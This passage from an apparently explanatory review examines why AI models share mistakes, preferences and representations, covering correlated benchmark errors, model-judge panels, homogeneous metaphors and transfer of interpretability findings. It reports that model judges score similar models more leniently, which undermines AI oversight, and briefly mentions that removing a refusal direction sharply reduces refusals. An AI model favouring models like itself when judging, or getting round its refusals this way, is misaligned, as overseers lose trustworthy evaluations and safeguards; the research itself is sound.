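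Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than classifiers built on CLIP did. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity collection, and that CLIP's much larger training set helped the classifiers built on it avoid those quirks.

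### Mistakes that language models share

Researchers studying large language models have mostly counted how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with published answers from the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) did the same with questions about pictures.

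| Questions | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Questions about pictures | 3 | 64–74% | 26–27% |

On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection between the two models. Models from different developers may therefore be less independent than they seem.

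Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a score that corrects for accuracy:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For example, two models that are each right half the time on four-option questions would agree on a third of them by chance. If they actually agree on 60%, the score is (0.6 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.4. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, the score between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

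This trend seems to favor shared data, since models that approach the truth should make fewer mistakes but needn't make the same ones. But wrong answer keys could also produce it, even if the models made their mistakes independently. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of which have the wrong official answer, and two models make mistakes independently, choosing among the wrong options at random. If each model gives the true answer 50% of the time, they choose the same option on about 35% of the questions that the test marks wrong for both. If each gives it 90% of the time, this rises to about 78%, because on most of the questions now marked wrong for both, both models gave the true answer and the official answer is wrong.

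Some of the official answers may be wrong. For 8.9% of the questions in the test about pictures, all usable answers agreed on an option other than the official one. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* treats these only as candidates for correction, because the models might share a mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests Goel and colleagues used, have spread to later benchmarks. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, but a question with a wrong official answer isn't necessarily hard.

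The format of a test can also create misleading patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions. This pattern depended on a single small model, and two pairs of near-duplicate models accounted for part of the remaining structure.

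### Panels of models

Developers often use language models as judges of other models' answers, and some combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5.

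Kohli's results are less vulnerable to wrong answer keys, because 100 people had labelled every item. Differences in difficulty explained between 7% and 14% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on the main dataset. The effective number for human annotators was 5.8. People also share a world, so a shared world isn't enough to make judges as dependent on each other as these models were. But careless slips lower the correlation between people, and the majority of the annotators defined the right answer.

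Adding more models to a vote doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Similarity also makes models less fair as judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama got more of the multiple-choice versions of the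 questions right (51% against 41%).

Some high correlations between models are weak evidence about their training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 568 questions. It measured error as the difference between the predicted probability and what happened. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical, even though neither made a mistake.

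*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closer to tracing errors to the web. Models from four developers overstated and understated the same properties of the world's writing systems. The paper attributes these shared errors to web text, which it describes as the only thing the models' development has in common. But other causes, such as similar fine-tuning, could contribute, and the study doesn't vary the training data.

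If shared data explains most of the similarity, agreement between web-trained models is mainly evidence of what the web contains, and a model trained on other sources would add more evidence than several more web-trained ones. If a shared world explains it, agreement is better evidence of the truth, but the correlated errors still weaken that evidence. Under either explanation, people who rely on several models should measure how often the models make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend doing this with a small set of examples with answers known to be correct.

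### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Models can also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used a text encoder to compare the answers. The average cosine similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and training on model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open.

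*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) replies that two answers to the same request will look similar just because they have the same subject. Even answers that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. But the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so a smaller effect remained.

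Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody has measured how much people's answers would vary, and that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The preference for the river comparison probably comes more from human writing than from the world, since a burning candle shows the passage of time just as well.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, seems to establish many of these preferences. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about subjects they did not test to teach a pretrained Llama model to answer requests. The model then had a favourite comparison for four of the five subjects they tested. When they added one example of the favourite comparison for each subject, the model used that comparison in 48% to 92% of its answers. One example that compared time to a sandwich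 had no such effect, and the model adopted an unusual comparison only after they repeated it five to seven times.

This is evidence that one model's preferences come from pretraining, but it doesn't show why other models share them. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appeared in the training text didn't by itself predict which comparison a model would prefer. If shared web data is the cause, more than the frequency of each comparison must matter.

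Post-training still affects how similar answers are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that the answers of two model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, became more similar in meaning during preference optimisation, which trains models on comparisons between better and worse answers. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), three instruction-tuned models gave less varied answers than a pretrained model without such tuning, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the model. Researchers using similar answers as evidence about pretraining data should therefore also compare models before post-training.

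### Applying what researchers learn about one model to another

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers encode. For example, Arditi and co-authors found a direction in language models' vectors associated with refusing requests. Removing it greatly reduced refusals, and adding it increased them. If models have similar representations, researchers might be able to translate such a direction into another model instead of searching for it again.

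Some evidence suggests that this could work. Huh and colleagues cite a study by Dravid and co-authors, which found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models, and one by Moschella and co-authors, who connected an encoder trained on one language to a decoder trained on another. Moschella's team didn't train a layer between the two, but used each input's similarities to other inputs as a common code. The vec2vec method also translates between text encoders. However, two models can have similar representations but reason differently, so a researcher who finds the same information in both still has to test whether they use it in the same way.

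If shared data explains the similarity, findings should carry over best between models trained on similar text, and worst for subjects that appear only in one developer's private data. If the shared world explains it, findings should carry over even between models trained on different data, as long as both have learned about the same part of the world. Neither explanation fits refusal well, because developers train assistants to refuse certain requests. If the same refusal direction works in several models, similar post-training is a more likely reason than web pages or the physical world.

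### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is one reason to expect findings to carry over widely. It holds that some summaries of the physical world are useful to almost any learner, that these are roughly the concepts people use, and that many kinds of minds and machines will therefore discover them.

In a box of gas at an even temperature, an observer can work out the temperature from any region. Once the temperature is known, measuring one corner reveals almost nothing more about a distant corner. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Wentworth's central theorem is that two learners with different internal models of the same data can translate natural latents into each other's terms.

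The theorem requires the models to have the same data, so it doesn't favour the shared-world explanation. A website's house style can be a natural latent. Any page reveals it, and a reader who knows it can learn little more about one page's style from another's. Two models trained on that website could both learn its style, although it is a fact about the site's editors. The hypothesis also requires that the most useful summaries of the data summarise the world. Collecting more kinds of data would help, but people would still have chosen what to photograph, scan or measure.

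Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Xeno-Interpretability*, that even if all models learn the same distinction, people may have no concept for it. Researchers might find where a model represents the distinction and change the model's behaviour by altering that representation, but still be unable to say what the distinction means. They argue that this is possible in principle because an idealised network has more possible internal properties than there are finite descriptions. This argument doesn't show that trained networks use any of the indescribable properties, a question they leave to future experiments.

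Whether findings carry over between models is a separate question from whether people can understand them. If shared data explains the similarity, people may have a better chance of understanding the findings, because there is good reason to expect models trained on human writing to learn human concepts. A model trained only on molecules or galaxies might learn just as much about the world but through concepts that people have never used.

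### Whether larger models make fewer false statements

Huh and colleagues suggest that if models represent reality more accurately as they grow, they should also hallucinate less, that is, make fewer false statements. This depends on the training data being diverse and losing little information about the world. Scale should therefore reduce some false statements more than others, depending on their cause.

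| Cause of a false statement | If larger models approach the world | If larger models approach the web's account of it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned too little from accurate data | Becomes less common | Becomes less common |
| Many pages repeat a mistake that other pages contradict | Becomes less common, if the model can work out which pages are right | Stays about as common as it is on the web |
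| Almost every page repeats the mistake or leaves out the fact | Becomes less common only if other data reveal the truth | Stays, and different models agree on it |

The evidence so far supports different explanations for different subjects. Larger language models mostly overcame the bias in how books mention colours, but larger vision-language models didn't make up for what captions leave out about position and time.

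A model with an accurate representation can still make false statements. Suppose 30% of sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "Sydney" a 30% chance, whether or not it represents Canberra as the capital. Post-training can make the model choose the true answer more often, but this is a separate step from learning an accurate representation.

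Cognitive biases offer another test, because some of them have no basis in the facts. A 90% survival rate is the same as a 10% mortality rate, but people often prefer a treatment described the first way. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated where language models get such biases. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction dataset. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data.

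Human writing is a plausible source of these biases, but models that learn from web text don't all develop the same ones. Although T5 and OLMo both learned largely from web text, after their original instruction tuning T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32 on one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The two models also differ in architecture, so Itzhak and colleagues can't attribute the difference in scores to pretraining data alone.

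Both explanations predict that larger models will reproduce the biases in their data, so they differ less on bias in general than they might seem to. Under either one, adding data that include what the original data left out, as specially written captions did, is a better remedy than building a larger model.

### Licensed, private and model-written data

More websites now block Common Crawl, and developers can also train on licensed archives, private records and text written by other models. The two explanations predict different effects on how similar models are.

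| Change in training data | If shared documents or web samples cause the similarity | If a shared world causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer licenses different archives | Models become less alike | Models stay alike on the facts that the archives have in common |
| All developers license the same archives | Models stay alike | Models stay alike |
| Developers add separate private measurements of the same things | Models become less alike | Models stay alike or become more so |
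| Developers replace web pages with text from the same few models | Models become more alike, including in their mistakes | Models become no more alike, because the text adds no new observations of the world |

The second row shows why licensing data doesn't necessarily make models more independent. If a few large publishers sell the same articles to every developer, models could share more documents than they did when each developer filtered its own selection of the web. No one could tell whether this had happened unless developers named the archives they license.

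Early evidence from 2026 is indirect. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that different models' answers have become more similar in overall meaning from one generation to the next, although other measures of similarity gave mixed results. The shared-data explanation predicts less similar answers if developers' data have become more different, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they have. Greater use of model-written text or more similar post-training could also have made the answers more alike.

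The river metaphor is weak evidence for the other side. It appeared in 90.2% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from the original study and in 80.5% of those they collected from 15 newer models. The drop may have nothing to do with training data, because the two sets used slightly different wording, the older answers came only from models whose weights anyone can download, and several of the newer models offered a list of metaphors instead of one.

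These studies compare what models write, so they don't show whether the models' representations have changed. Koepke and colleagues did compare representations and found that newer language models no longer became steadily more similar to a vision model as their reasoning improved. But they didn't know how the newer models' training data differed from the older models', and developers had also changed post-training.

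A developer could test these predictions by continuing to train some copies of a model on separate licensed archives and others on the same archive. Copies of one model would start out unusually alike, so the developer should repeat the test with models trained from scratch. The developer should also measure accuracy using questions whose answers people have checked. If models trained on text generated by the same few models grew more alike but no more accurate, shared data would be the likely cause. If models trained on separate measurements grew more alike and more accurate, that would favour the shared-world explanation.

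Model-written text can sometimes add knowledge if something other than the model checks it. A proof checker can confirm a new proof, and running a program can show whether it works. Models trained on checked text might become more alike because they have all learned correct mathematics, so researchers should distinguish checked from unchecked text when they measure how model-written text affects similarity.
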